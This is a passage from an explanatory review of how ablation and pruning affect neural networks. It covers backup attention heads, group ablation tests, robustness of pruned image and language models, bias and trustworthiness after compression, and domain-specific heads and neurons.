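Gong and colleagues tested whether their score, conditional co-ablation, ranked the eight known backups above the other 133 candidates. They report the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup; guessing gives 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, and the best standard importance score from the intact model scored 0.665. Measuring each head's effect only after removing the name movers, without subtracting its effect before the removal, gave 0.758. When they changed the replacement value, conditional co-ablation scored between 0.941 and 0.974.

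Despite the score of 0.941, only four of the ranking's top eight heads were backups, and about six of its top twenty were. The test is also somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues had found the backups by ablating the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore assembled another reference set of five heads, using only attention patterns and direct contributions in the intact model. On this set, the method scored 0.983, while single ablation scored 0.444.

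Exposing these backups depends on which three influential heads the tester removes. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. Removing these sets gave an average score of only 0.40.

A tester can also find useful candidates without removing anything. Ranking heads by how closely their output strength tracked that of the name movers scored 0.93. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only scores that consider each component separately. But Gong and colleagues also tested removing the name movers together with the top eight heads from each ranking. Removing conditional co-ablation's top eight came closer to the effect of removing the known backups than removing the top eight from this ranking did.

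The evidence from other models is weaker, because no one has labeled their backups. In each of eight models, Gong and colleagues removed four heads that help the model continue a repeated sequence, along with ten more heads that the method chose. This did more damage in every model than removing the same four with ten random heads. But choosing the ten by ordinary single ablation did more damage than the method in three of the eight models, and a gradient-based score did slightly better than the method on average across model families. The method has clearly beaten intact-model scores only on one circuit in one small model.

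### Are they really backups?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much apparent self-repair occurs because a deletion ends the ongoing opposition they found between components, not because a backup switches on. Both would look the same after a single deletion, but researchers can distinguish them by gradually changing the earlier signal. The response of a backup should stay flat until the change passes some threshold and then rise, while the response of a component that was already opposing the signal should change linearly.

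They applied this test to the indirect object task by gradually replacing the signal in two of the name movers with the signal for the opposite name. Of the ten later heads that the change could reach, seven responded linearly, and all seven opposed the name movers. The strongest, with a slope seven times as steep as the next, was a head that earlier research had identified as suppressing whatever token the model is about to predict.

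Ahmad and colleagues also object that ablation often makes a larger change than any real input would. Replacing a name mover's output with its mean should remove the difference between the two names. But it pushed the signal outside the range between its two natural values in 40 percent of prompt pairs for one name mover and 8 percent for the other. Some of the observed compensation may therefore be a response to signals the model would not normally produce.

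Gong and colleagues' own data partly support this account. They weakened the name movers in steps of 25 percent and measured how much ablating a backup lowered the margin at each step. The average drop rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The increases are almost equal, with no sign of a threshold, so the backup heads are better described as weakly active in the intact model than as switched off.

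The evidence that opposition explains everything is less convincing. On Ahmad and colleagues' main true-or-false task, a curve predicted the held-out measurements better than a straight line did, although the curvature was small. Two of the heads they classed as backups showed no measurable response. One of these, head 6 in layer 10, is Gong and colleagues' example of a backup. Its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed all three name movers. The two experiments changed different numbers of name movers and measured different effects, so they don't directly conflict, but standing opposition has not yet explained this head's behavior.

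A head can also fit both descriptions. Suppose its contribution to the right answer is 0.15 − 0.10λ, where λ is the strength of the name movers' signal. The head opposes the name movers in proportion to their signal, but its contribution also triples when that signal is removed, from 0.05 in normal operation (λ = 1) to 0.15 (λ = 0).

The objection therefore undermines the idea that networks keep dedicated backups, but it doesn't make single-component tests safer. Removing all eleven heads still does almost twice the damage that their separate effects predict, and Gong and colleagues' two mathematical results hold regardless of the mechanism. A large intervention also isn't artificial when the question is whether to prune, because pruning makes the same change permanently. To test whether components compensate for each other on real inputs, the tester should instead use gradual changes within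 the natural range.

### Testing groups of components

An auditor should start by removing every component on the proposed pruning list together, because the pruned network will lack all of them. Testing components separately can understate their combined effect. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) studied ten small transformers trained to sort. Ablating selected components one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, but ablating them together lowered it by 43.8. In one network, the separate ablations slightly improved accuracy on average, while the joint ablation cut it from 73 percent to zero.

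This does not reveal a backup whose main component is not on the list. To find one, the auditor has to remove components known to matter for a skill and then test the listed ones again. Conditional co-ablation does this, but someone has to supply the set of important components. An incomplete set may be enough, since removing just one name mover in the indirect object task still gave a score of 0.94. Including irrelevant heads is more harmful. Adding four of them to the three name movers lowered the score to 0.74.

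If no such set is available, the auditor has to choose groups some other way, and the choice can determine the result. Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and comparing the two. Removing random groups or groups of heads with the same role revealed only small differences. A greedy search, which repeatedly added the head that most increased the difference, found gaps of up to 87 percent of the original margin. These groups usually mixed heads with different roles, so a person would be unlikely to guess them. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) selects groups of heads from the weights alone and ablates each group, which requires no prior theory of what the heads do.

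Removing a larger group of heads does not always cause more damage. In the indirect object task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads lowered the margin by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 circuit heads lowered it by about 4.7. With the circuit gone, the other 118 heads together pushed toward the wrong name. An auditor who tested only the largest group would have underestimated the circuit's effect, so it helps to try several sizes and compare each with random groups of the same size. Because all these tests leave the weights fixed, they can't show whether a lost function would return after retraining.

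The available compute limits how many groups of components anyone can test. The table gives the number of runs for each test, including one run of the intact model for the first two. Each run is a forward pass (one computation of the model's outputs) over the whole set of test prompts.

| Test | GPT-2 small (144 heads) | Llama-3.1-8B (1,024 heads) |
|---|---|---|
| Each head alone | 145 | 1,025 |
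| Conditional co-ablation, one important set | 284 | about 2,040 |
| Every pair | 10,296 | 523,776 |
| Every group of three | 487,344 | about 178 million |

Gong and colleagues scanned Llama-3.1-8B in six minutes on one graphics processor, using 48 short prompts. At that speed, testing every pair of heads would take about 26 hours, and testing every group of three would take about a year. Once the single-head results are in, an auditor who suspects one particular head can test it with each possible partner in 1,023 further runs, which take about three minutes.

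## Testing pruned networks on unusual, harder and shifted inputs

Engineers routinely prune networks by deleting half of the weights or more. If test accuracy barely changes, they often conclude that the deleted weights, as a group, did nothing. Researchers have tested many pruned networks on other inputs to see whether that conclusion still holds.

If a pruned network performs worse on the new inputs, the deleted weights may have carried the behavior that broke. Or the network may have lost capacity in general, and the behavior was so fragile that deleting almost any weights would have damaged it. The drop reveals something about those particular weights only if the first explanation is right. A control can distinguish the two explanations by deleting different weights that do the same damage on the reference data. If the behavior breaks in the control too, the choice of weights did not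 cause the drop.

### Prune potential

Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, measured how much of an image classifier they could delete before its accuracy on a given kind of image suffered. They call this share the network's prune potential. For a network with weights θ and a distribution D of images x with correct labels y, it is

P(θ, D) = max over c of (1 − ‖c‖₀ / ‖θ‖₀), subject to E_D[ℓ(y, f_pruned(x)) − ℓ(y, f_full(x))] ≤ δ.

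The mask c has a 1 for every weight kept and a 0 for every weight removed, and ‖·‖₀ counts nonzero entries. The loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the pruned network's error rate may exceed the full network's by at most δ, which Liebenwein and colleagues set at 0.5 percentage points.

Suppose a network misclassifies 8 percent of ordinary images, and removing 50, 70, 85 and 95 percent of its weights raises that to 8.1, 8.2, 8.4 and 9.5 percent. Its prune potential on ordinary images is 85 percent. If the full network misclassifies 20 percent of foggy images, and the same pruning raises that to 20.3, 21, 23 and 30 percent, its prune potential on foggy images is only 50 percent.

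The constraint resembles the average ablation effect Δ(c, D), except that it is measured after retraining. Liebenwein and colleagues trained a network, deleted the lowest-ranked weights, retrained the rest on the original schedule, and repeated the cycle, so the surviving weights could partly compensate for the deleted ones. The maximum covers only the masks that this procedure produced, and a better procedure might find a higher value.

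The team used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, a larger collection in 1,000 classes. For the shifted test, they used versions of the test images with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion, at the third of five severity levels. They pruned either single weights or whole filters, which are the counterpart of neurons in these networks.

| Network | Weights, ordinary images | Weights, corrupted images | Filters, ordinary images | Filters, corrupted images |
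|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 (CIFAR-10) | 84.9% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 55.3% |
| VGG16 (CIFAR-10) | 98.0% | 80.9% | 85.4% | 66.3% |
| WRN16-8 (CIFAR-10) | 98.0% | 95.7% | 86.2% | 75.7% |
| ResNet18 (ImageNet) | 85.8% | 63.6% | 13.7% | 13.5% |

The figures for corrupted images are averages over the types of corruption. With weight pruning, the share of weights that WRN16-8 has to keep rises by only 2.3 percentage points on these images, but that more than doubles it, from 2.0 to 4.3 percent. In VGG16 the share rises almost tenfold, from 2.0 to 19.1 percent.

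Some corruptions reduced prune potential much more than average. Under three kinds of random pixel noise, the ResNet20's prune potential was close to zero, so even light pruning lowered accuracy by more than half a percentage point. JPEG compression made little difference. Chance may account for part of the drop under noise, because accuracy varied more between runs on corrupted images, and that variation alone can make a retrained network miss the half-point margin. But Liebenwein and colleagues saw the same trends with other margins.

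They then added nine of the corruptions to the training images. The ResNet20's prune potential on this wider mixture was again about 85 percent, so a network with 15 percent of the weights could handle the corruptions if it was trained on them. This is evidence against a simple shortage of capacity as the explanation. On corruptions left out of training, the results improved but were still low or erratic in some cases, even though the training set contained other corruptions of the same four types. None of the four pruning methods deleted weights at random, so the experiments can't show whether the deleted weights had a special role in handling noise.

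### Which images pruned networks get wrong

Average accuracy does not show on which inputs pruning reduces accuracy. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 ImageNet classifiers at each of several levels of pruning, gradually deleting the smallest weights during training. For each of 50,000 test images, they compared the unpruned networks' most common label with the pruned networks' most common label. They also checked whether accuracy on each class changed by more or less than overall accuracy did.

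| Version | Accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change | Images whose most common label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |
| Unpruned, 16-bit weights | 76.7% | 58 | 2,019 |

The last row comes from quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits without deleting any. About 2,000 images changed label there too, so similar counts at 30 and 50 percent pruning are weak evidence that deleting weights does harm. A test at the 5 percent significance level will also flag about 50 of 1,000 classes by chance. The numbers of changed images and flagged classes clearly exceed these baselines at 90 percent pruning, but not at 30 percent.

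Many of the affected images were hard to classify or badly labeled. The unpruned networks classified only 40 percent of the affected images correctly. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe a sample of images, without telling them which ones pruning had affected. Of the affected images, 20 percent had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9 percent of the others. In addition, 44 percent of the affected images required a choice between very similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9 percent of the others. Some of the changed answers therefore don't show that the network lost a useful skill.

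Pruned networks also did worse on corrupted images. At 90 percent pruning, accuracy relative to the unpruned network fell by 40 percent under shot noise, a kind of random speckle, but by only 8 percent when the brightness changed. Hooker and colleagues suggest that much of a network's seemingly excess capacity helps with unusual inputs. Their experiment can't show which weights help, because it didn't compare pruning with random deletion.

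Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, did include random deletion. They pruned two kinds of network that classify chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. The X-ray training set had 44,625 images with no disease but only 88 of pneumomediastinum, which is air in the middle of the chest. They tested four pruning methods, removing up to 95 percent of the weights in steps of 5 percentage points. For each condition, they recorded the pruning level at which average precision, a measure of how well the network ranks true cases above false ones, first fell by a fifth.

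Rare conditions generally reached that point earlier than common ones, and they lost more at 95 percent pruning. This happened with all four methods, including random deletion. Two of the other methods chose which weights to delete before the network trained on any medical images, so those weights could not have held anything learned about rare diseases. A general loss of capacity is therefore a likelier explanation than the removal of weights that specialized in rare conditions. Khalid and colleagues suggest that a network learns common conditions through many overlapping pathways and rare ones through few.

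The choice of weights still affected how much performance the networks lost. SNIP, which keeps the weights to which the training loss is most sensitive, did best overall, while random deletion ruined performance at low levels of pruning. But this comparison is confounded, because SNIP's networks were trained after pruning and the randomly pruned ones were not. The random control also matched the other methods in the number of weights removed, not in the overall damage caused.

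### Pruned networks that stay robust

Pruning can also improve performance on shifted inputs. In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) compared six pruning methods on five image networks. They deleted 50 to 95 percent of the weights and trained each version five times on CIFAR-10. Two traditional methods, which deleted small weights during training or at its end, made the networks less accurate on corrupted images, especially at high levels of pruning. The other four often produced networks that were more accurate on these images than the unpruned ones.

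These four methods come from research on "lottery tickets", small subnetworks that can match the full network. Two of them repeatedly prune a network and retrain what remains on the full schedule, and one also resets the surviving weights to their values from early in training. Both methods gave moderate gains on ordinary and corrupted images. The other two start with a random network and, without training its weights, search for ones whose removal improves accuracy. These methods gave larger gains on corrupted images, sometimes with slightly lower accuracy on ordinary ones.

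One of these retraining methods is nearly the same as Liebenwein and colleagues' procedure, yet the two teams reached different conclusions, partly because they measured different things. Diffenderfer and colleagues averaged accuracy over all corruptions, while a prune potential applies a half-point margin to one corruption at a time. A network that gains ten points under blur and loses two under noise may be more accurate on average, but its loss under noise exceeds the margin. Pruning also raised the ResNet20's average error on corrupted images, by about two points more than on ordinary ones, so averaging doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Network size probably matters too, because Diffenderfer and colleagues expect pruned networks to be robust only when the original has ample spare capacity, and the ResNet20 is small.

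These gains show what a small network can do, but not that the deleted weights were inert in the original network. The surviving weights can learn a different solution during retraining, and the two methods that never train the weights don't start from a trained network.

Accuracy on ordinary test data is often a good guide to how accurate a pruned network will be on shifted inputs. In *Models Out Of Line* (2022), Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues studied the same families of pruning methods on three network designs. Networks with higher accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images were usually also more accurate on a newly collected set of similar photographs and on images with altered brightness or contrast. This relationship broke down for pixelated and noisy images. Among networks pruned before training, higher accuracy on ordinary images sometimes came with lower accuracy on noisy ones.

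Fridovich-Keil and colleagues relate this to spatial frequency. Brightness changes are low-frequency because they affect large areas evenly, while noise is high-frequency because it varies from pixel to pixel. Ordinary accuracy was a better guide when the training images contained disturbances similar in frequency to those in the test. This fits the partial recovery that Liebenwein and colleagues achieved by training on corrupted images.

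Ordinary test accuracy is therefore most reliable when the new images resemble the training images in these fine details, and least reliable when a network is pruned after training, retrained only on clean images, and then exposed to noise. But even at low frequencies the relationship varied between network designs, and no single measurement predicted performance on every kind of shift.

### Facts survive pruning better than reasoning

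Engineers usually check a pruned language model's perplexity and its answers to multiple-choice questions about facts. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) tested compressed models on more than 40 datasets and found that both can look acceptable after a model has lost much of its ability to solve multi-step problems. The table gives scores in percent for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), GSM8K, MATH-500 (harder mathematics problems) and IFBench (following precise instructions).

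| Version | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH-500 | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.4 | 76.8 | 30.2 | 28.3 |
| Half the weights deleted with Wanda | 40.6 | 19.5 | 7.6 | 20.7 |
| Half the weights deleted with SparseGPT | 48.3 | 36.9 | 8.4 | 25.0 |
| Half the depth removed, then retrained | 60.9 | 30.0 | 5.6 | 14.0 |
| Narrower layers, then retrained | 58.0 | 51.6 | 12.4 | 12.7 |

SparseGPT is a pruning method that adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones. The last two versions come from the chipmaker Nvidia, which trained the pruned models to imitate the original.

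Guessing explains part of the contrast between factual recall and reasoning. MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing scores about 25 percent. The model pruned with Wanda kept two thirds of its MMLU score but only 43 percent of the part above chance. It kept 25 percent of its score on GSM8K, where guessing gains almost nothing. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, its score fell from 33.3 to 23.3 percent. This is 70 percent of the original performance by Von Rad and colleagues' measure, although the pruned model did no better than guessing. Reasoning still declined more than factual recall, but the difference is smaller than it appears from the raw scores.

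Pruning can hurt reasoning more than it hurts simpler tasks even if no weights are specialized for reasoning, because errors accumulate over steps. A model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time gets ten steps right in a row 82 percent of the time. If pruning lowers the per-step figure to 90 percent, the ten-step figure falls to 35 percent. Accuracy therefore drops by 8 percentage points on a one-step question and by 47 on a ten-step problem.

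One experiment shows that it matters which weights are deleted. SparseGPT makes that choice using a sample of text called calibration data, which is ordinary web text by default. When von Rad and colleagues used mathematics and science problems instead, the pruned Llama model's GSM8K score rose from 36.9 to 55 percent, while performance on factual questions held up. Both versions had the same share of weights removed, so the smaller number of weights cannot explain almost half of the original loss in score. However, SparseGPT also uses the sample to adjust the remaining weights, so some of the improvement may have come from that adjustment.

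Multiple-choice tests can miss the damage done by removing layers. The model that lost the latter half of its layers scored within a point of the original on MMLU but lost 47 points on GSM8K. The narrower model, after the same kind of retraining, lost only 25 points on GSM8K. In a further comparison, von Rad and colleagues found signs that the reduced depth did the damage, rather than the position of the deleted layers. This suggests that the model lost capacity for computing in successive steps, rather than a special function of the last layers. Because the model was retrained after the deletion, its MMLU score shows that a shallower model could recover or relearn what MMLU requires, not that the deleted layers were inert.

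The losses also depend on the model. Qwen-2.5-7B still scored 75.8 percent on GSM8K, down from 86.7, after Wanda deleted half of its weights. Larger models generally lost less than smaller ones. Pruning hurt performance in languages other than English more than it hurt factual recall in English, but languages with little training data did not consistently lose more than those with plenty.

### The Junk DNA hypothesis

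Yin and colleagues proposed that the smallest weights of a pretrained language model hold knowledge needed for difficult tasks. They call this the Junk DNA hypothesis, after stretches of DNA that biologists once thought useless. If they are right, deleting more and more of the smallest weights will hurt performance on hard tasks first and most.

To test it, they varied the difficulty of a task while keeping its subject matter the same. For example, they gave Vicuna-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, MMLU questions with two, three or four options, or put between zero and five worked examples in the prompt. They could delete 14 percent of the weights with no loss of accuracy when the prompt had five examples, but not when it had none. Pruning generally lowered the model's score by a larger percentage on harder versions of a task, and pruning with Wanda and SparseGPT gave similar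 results.

The test with different numbers of options has a weakness, because Yin and colleagues divide the drop in score by the original score, and guessing earns a higher score when there are fewer options. A model that falls from 60 percent to guessing level (50 percent) on two-option questions loses 17 percent of its score, while one that falls from 45 percent to guessing level (25 percent) on four-option questions loses 44 percent. The harder four-option version would show the larger loss even if the model had lost all ability to answer the questions in both cases. This problem doesn't affect the tests that changed only the number of worked examples or the length of a supporting text.

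The lasting damage that Yin and colleagues saw after fine-tuning could still reflect lost capacity. Two further treatments of the language model RoBERTa help to separate capacity from stored knowledge. In one, the researchers froze the small weights and fine-tuned only the others. In the other, they deleted the small weights and let them grow back during fine-tuning.

Letting the small weights grow back after pruning worked less well than keeping their original values, whether frozen or not. The researchers could freeze the smallest 90 percent of the weights on easier tasks, and up to 70 percent on harder ones, without any loss. Regrowth gives the network its adjustable weights back, so the small weights mattered as more than spare capacity. Pretraining had given them useful values that fine-tuning did not recreate.

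This is good evidence that the small weights store something, but weaker evidence that they matter specifically for hard tasks, since hard tasks may be more sensitive to damage of any kind. To test this, Yin and colleagues also compressed the model by quantization, which harmed performance less consistently. The rank correlation between the amount of compression and the loss in performance was at least 0.975 for pruning in every setting they listed, but between 0.32 and 0.87 for quantization. However, modest quantization does little harm, so the two kinds of compression were not matched for damage. A better control would delete a random set of weights that lowers performance on an easy task by as much as pruning the small weights does, and then compare performance on hard tasks.

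### Bias, dialect and safety

Pruning can change a model's answers without changing its perplexity. In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) pruned three language models and gave them 12,148 questions from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. Each question describes people from different groups but gives too little information to answer. The options are a stereotyped answer, its opposite, and "unknown", which is correct. Each version of each model answered every question five times. The table shows the effect of deleting half the weights with Wanda.

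| Model | Perplexity | Share of stereotyped answers | Questions that gained a stereotyped answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 8.94 → 13.10 | 6.5% → 6.5% | 1.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.37 → 4.52 | 28.2% → 51.9% | 41.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.44 → 5.66 | 14.9% → 14.4% | 7.9% |

The last column covers only questions to which the original model never gave a stereotyped answer in five attempts. Perplexity predicted bias poorly. It barely changed in Mistral, where stereotyped answers almost doubled, and rose by almost half in Gemma, where the share of stereotyped answers stayed the same.

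Rath and Maliakkal emphasize that at 70 percent pruning, between 47 and 59 percent of previously unaffected questions drew at least one stereotyped answer. Much of this may be guessing. The pruned Gemma model chose the stereotyped answer 33.2 percent of the time and "unknown" 33.7 percent of the time, almost exactly what random choice among three options would give. A model that guessed independently on each of five attempts would give at least one stereotyped answer on 1 − (2/3)⁵ = 87 percent of questions. Guessing can't explain the result for Mistral at 50 percent pruning, which chose the stereotyped answer 51.9 percent of the time, well above one third.

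Randomly deleting 50 percent of the weights did too much damage to be much use as a control. It raised Mistral's perplexity to 97,849 and made its answers effectively random. Deleting the smallest weights is a more informative comparison. This raised Mistral's perplexity more than Wanda did, to 6.29, but raised the share of stereotyped answers less, to about 41 percent. The choice of weights therefore seems to matter in this model. Rath and Maliakkal suggest that Wanda keeps the weights that produce fluent text and discards those that help the model recognize when it lacks information. They did not test this by restoring particular weights, and the other two models showed no such effect at 50 percent pruning.

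Pruning moves other measures of trustworthiness in different directions. Von Rad and colleagues tested pruned models with TrustLLM, a collection of tests for safety, fairness, privacy and related qualities. After Wanda deleted half of its weights, Llama-3.1-8B kept only 40 percent of its reasoning score but all of its safety score, which measures how well it refuses harmful requests and resists attempts to get around its safeguards. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 79 percent of its reasoning score and 77 percent of its safety score, while its privacy score rose by 8 percent.

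Across 17 combinations of model and compression method, retained performance had a correlation of −0.04 with retained safety, 0.36 with retained fairness and 0.33 with retained privacy. Von Rad and colleagues conclude that performance can't be used as a proxy for any of the three. The safety result is fairly clear, but with 17 cases a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so fairness and privacy could still be moderately linked to performance. Truthfulness, ethics and robustness were strongly correlated with performance, at between 0.73 and 0.90.

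Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, also used TrustLLM and found both losses and gains. Pruning individual weights in Qwen2.5-7B with Wanda raised the ethics score slightly, from 83.8 to 84.4 percent, but lowered robustness from 67.1 to 61.0 percent. Pruning Llama-3.1-8B with SparseGPT raised the fairness score from 36.0 to 44.1 percent, whereas von Rad and colleagues had found a loss of 29 percent for the same model and method. The two teams used different calibration data, among other differences, and their disagreement suggests that a fairness result from one setup may not hold in another. Neither team compared these scores with those of a randomly pruned model.

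An improved score can also result from damage to the model. When Lin and colleagues used Wanda to delete two of every four neighboring weights in the Llama model, its fairness score doubled to 72 percent, but its ethics score fell from 81 to 60 percent and its robustness score from 72 to 47 percent. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) found a clearer case in Llama-2-13B. As they deleted more of its smallest weights, the toxicity of its text dropped almost to zero, because the text was no longer intelligible English and the automatic classifier detected nothing offensive in it. On tests where the model had to choose between answers, bias usually stayed the same or increased.

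Xu and colleagues also measured perplexity on African American English and standard American English, in both tweets and books. The unpruned model did worse on African American English. Pruning raised perplexity on both dialects and did not narrow the gap. Even with half its weights removed, the model predicted standard English better than the unpruned model predicted African American English. A pruned model that meets a perplexity limit on standard English may therefore be far over that limit on African American English.

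Changes for different groups can also cancel out in an overall score, as they can in an average ablation effect. Quantizing Llama-2-13B to 8 bits raised its BBQ bias score for age by 9.4 points and lowered its score for combinations of race and gender by 1.2. Changes in individual answers can cancel out too. Rath and Maliakkal cite earlier work by Dutta and colleagues in which quantization switched 5 to 13.6 percent of answers between right and wrong while accuracy fell by less than 2 percent. Comparing the compressed model's answers with the original's would reveal such changes without new test data.

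## Finding heads, neurons and experts that are needed only in some domains

When a pruned network fails on new inputs, researchers usually can't tell from the failure which of the deleted weights were needed for those inputs. They can learn more by ablating the same head, neuron or expert separately on several domains, such as code, mathematics and encyclopedia articles.

### Attention heads that are dormant on some text

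An attention head gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights have to add up to 1. The head also computes a vector from each token, called its "value", and outputs the weighted average of these values. The weights can't all be zero, so when a head's output wouldn't be useful, the head in many language models puts nearly all its weight on the first token. That token's value is close to zero, so the head's output is too. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

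Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, call a head dormant when it adds almost nothing in this way and active when it adds a substantial amount. The same head can switch between the two. They first showed this in a transformer with one head and one block of neurons, trained on strings of characters. Three trigger characters, "t", "e" and the space, were always followed by a copy of the character before them. Every other character was followed by a random one, with probabilities that depended on the current character. The head learned to attend to the character before a trigger, and to the sink the rest of the time. Zeroing the head made predictions after triggers worse than random guessing and left the other predictions unaffected. On a test set without those three characters, the head would have looked inert.

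Their analysis of this toy model explains how sinks form. If the first token's value is small, attending to it does little harm, so training shifts more attention there when the head isn't useful. The more attention the token gets, the more training shrinks its value. When they replaced the step that forces the attention weights to add up to 1, the sinks disappeared. A dormant head therefore isn't necessarily untrained or left over, because training may have reduced its effect on inputs where it isn't useful.

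In the language model Llama-2-7B, head 25 in layer 16 attends to the attention sink on Wikipedia articles but not on samples from GitHub, which are mostly code. When Guo and colleagues zeroed the head's output, the loss rose substantially on the GitHub samples and hardly changed on the Wikipedia ones. An engineer who used only Wikipedia as reference data could delete this head and damage the model's ability to predict code.

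Guo and colleagues chose this head because its trigger is easy to recognize. They report that many other heads also depend on context, some in subtler ways, so a tester can't expect to guess every head's trigger in advance.

### How many heads are inactive

Attention to the first token is an unreliable sign that a head is inactive. A head may spread its attention over several tokens that all have small values, or attend mostly to the first token and still produce a sizable output. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, therefore compared six measures:

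- the average attention weight on the first token
- how narrowly the head concentrates its attention
- the size of the first token's value
- the average size of all the values
- the size of the head's output at the last token
- the average size of its output over all tokens

They used each measure both on its own and relative to the other heads in the same layer, which gave 12 definitions of "inactive". These definitions often pick out different heads. When each one flagged about 10 percent of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, only 58 percent of the heads flagged by either of the two most similar definitions were flagged by both.

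The researchers tested the definitions on 14 models using the multiple-choice questions in MMLU. For each question, they simultaneously zeroed every head that met a given definition. The table shows the largest share of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1 percent of the original.

| Model | Judged by attention to the first token | Judged by the best other definition |
|---|---|---|
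| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

The average size of a head's output, relative to the rest of its layer, was the best definition for 8 of the 14 models. The 12.2 percent figure is probably a little too high, because it uses whichever definition and threshold did best on MMLU itself.

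The researchers chose which heads to zero separately for each question, so the 12 percent figure also doesn't show what share of heads an engineer could delete. A head zeroed on one question may have been active on the next. If every head were idle on a different 12 percent of questions, the result would be the same, yet no head would be safe to remove permanently.

MMLU doesn't measure how zeroing heads affects the text a model writes, because the model answers each question in a single pass, by comparing the probabilities of four options. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues note that a model writing a long answer has more chances to fail, since zeroing one wrong head can spoil everything that follows. MMLU also averages over 57 subjects, so a serious loss in one may barely change the score. The researchers could zero even more heads on two other tests, 21.4 percent on PIQA (everyday physical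 knowledge) and 14.5 percent on WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), but these are also multiple-choice.

Which heads look inactive can depend on the test. In OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, the researchers set the threshold for first-token attention so that it flagged 15 percent of heads as inactive. On MMLU, this flagged more than 60 percent of the heads in layer 23, while on PIQA it flagged many heads in early layers, including more than half of those in layer 3. When they used output size instead, the share of heads flagged in each layer was nearly the same on all three tests. They conclude that output size measures inactivity independently of the dataset. But two tests can flag the same number of heads in a layer and still flag different heads.

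### Neurons that matter in one domain

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for specialized neurons in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks from four domains: language (such as grammatical agreement), formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of similar prompts with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". They estimated a neuron's importance by multiplying how much its activation differed between the two prompts by how sensitive the model's preference between the two answers was to that activation.

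For each task, they took the 0.1 percent of neurons with the highest estimates. They then tested the model on all the other tasks while replacing those neurons' activations with the ones from the other prompt in the pair.

| Domain the neurons came from | Loss of accuracy on other tasks in that domain | Loss of accuracy in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
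| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| All task pairs | 25.9% | 2.5% |

Someone who tested the language neurons only on arithmetic, physical and social questions might well have called them inert. The effect was similar under mean and zero ablation. GPT-2, a smaller model that could not do the reasoning tasks, had separate neurons for language but no clear separation between neurons for the three kinds of reasoning. Tests on small models may therefore miss specialized neurons that larger models have.

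This is good evidence that domain-specific neurons exist. But Han and colleagues started with the neurons that mattered most to some task, so we can't use their results to estimate how common domain-specific neurons are among those that look inert.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, compared both ends of the ranking in six mixture-of-experts models, the kind in which a router picks a few experts for each token. They scored neuron i on a domain's text D as

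I_i(D) = ‖w_i‖ × √(sum over tokens of (p × a_i)²),

where a_i is the neuron's activation, p is the weight that the router gives to its expert (zero if the router doesn't pick it), and ‖w_i‖ is the size of the neuron's output weights. A neuron therefore scores highly on a domain if it adds a lot to the residual stream there.

The domains were chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. The top 6.25 percent of neurons from two separate samples of the same domain overlapped by 58 to 74 percent, depending on the model. The overlap between different domains was 15 to 24 percent. Random sets would overlap by about 6 percent.

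They then tried removing three sets of neurons, each 10 percent of the total: those that scored highest on one domain, those that scored low across all domains, and a random selection. The table shows the results in percent for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. HumanEval and MBPP require the model to write short programs, and C-Eval is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in Chinese.

| Test | Original | Low-ranked neurons removed | Random neurons removed | Top neurons for the test's domain removed |
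|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 98.2 | 95.1 | 93.3 | 0.0 |
| MBPP | 86.6 | 89.6 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
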